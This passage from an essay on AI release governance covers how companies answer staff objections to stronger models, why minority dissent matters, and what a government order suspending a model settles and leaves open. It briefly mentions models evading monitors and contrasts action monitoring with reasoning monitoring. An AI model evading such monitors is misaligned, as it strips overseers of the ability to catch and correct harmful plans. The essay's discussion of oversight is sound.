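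Whether that answer is good enough depends on what the monitors are for. Watching a model's actions may catch it deleting files, but reading its reasoning could reveal the plan before it deletes any. The later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading some monitors suggests that the researchers had identified a real trend. That doesn't mean OpenAI should have withheld GPT-6 Astra, because other considerations can outweigh a correct objection. The IETF's test would be whether anyone had answered the researchers' particular point, and whether they thought the answer dealt with it.

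In November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were again reported to have objected to stronger models. Such reports show that people raised concerns, but readers can seldom tell from them whether an objection reached the decision-maker or what reply it got. They are also a poor guide to how common the view is, because 50 objectors are enough for a news story but make up only 1 per cent of a company of 5,000. Even so, a company should not be reassured because the objectors are few, since the people with the best evidence at Thiokol and on the battery company's panel were in a minority.

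Some of this dissent might never become public if the person who makes the release decision answered employees' objections in writing, because those employees would have less reason to call a journalist. This works mainly for objections to a particular model. An employee who thinks the company should not build stronger models at all objects to its strategy, and a reply about one model's test results will not resolve that objection.

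### An order from outside

In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Because the decision came from outside the company, it did not depend on whether Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer agreed.

Officials have no stake in a launch, and a chief executive can't dismiss them. But like other outside reviewers, they may be too cautious, and they usually know less about the model than the people who built it. They may also favour one company over another for political reasons, so somebody needs to be able to check their reasoning too.

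An order against one model does not solve the problem of competition between developers either. It holds back one company while the others carry on, as OpenAI's restraint did in September. Jackson was still asking then for a regulatory framework in which governments would assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release. Such a framework could apply the same limit to every developer and keep models unreleased by default until they met it.

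Without one, officials have to find out about a danger in time to act, and a company may not know what would satisfy them. A government that suspends a model should therefore say what evidence would end the suspension and who will judge that evidence. The American offshore rules do something similar by settling who may restart a job after someone has stopped it.
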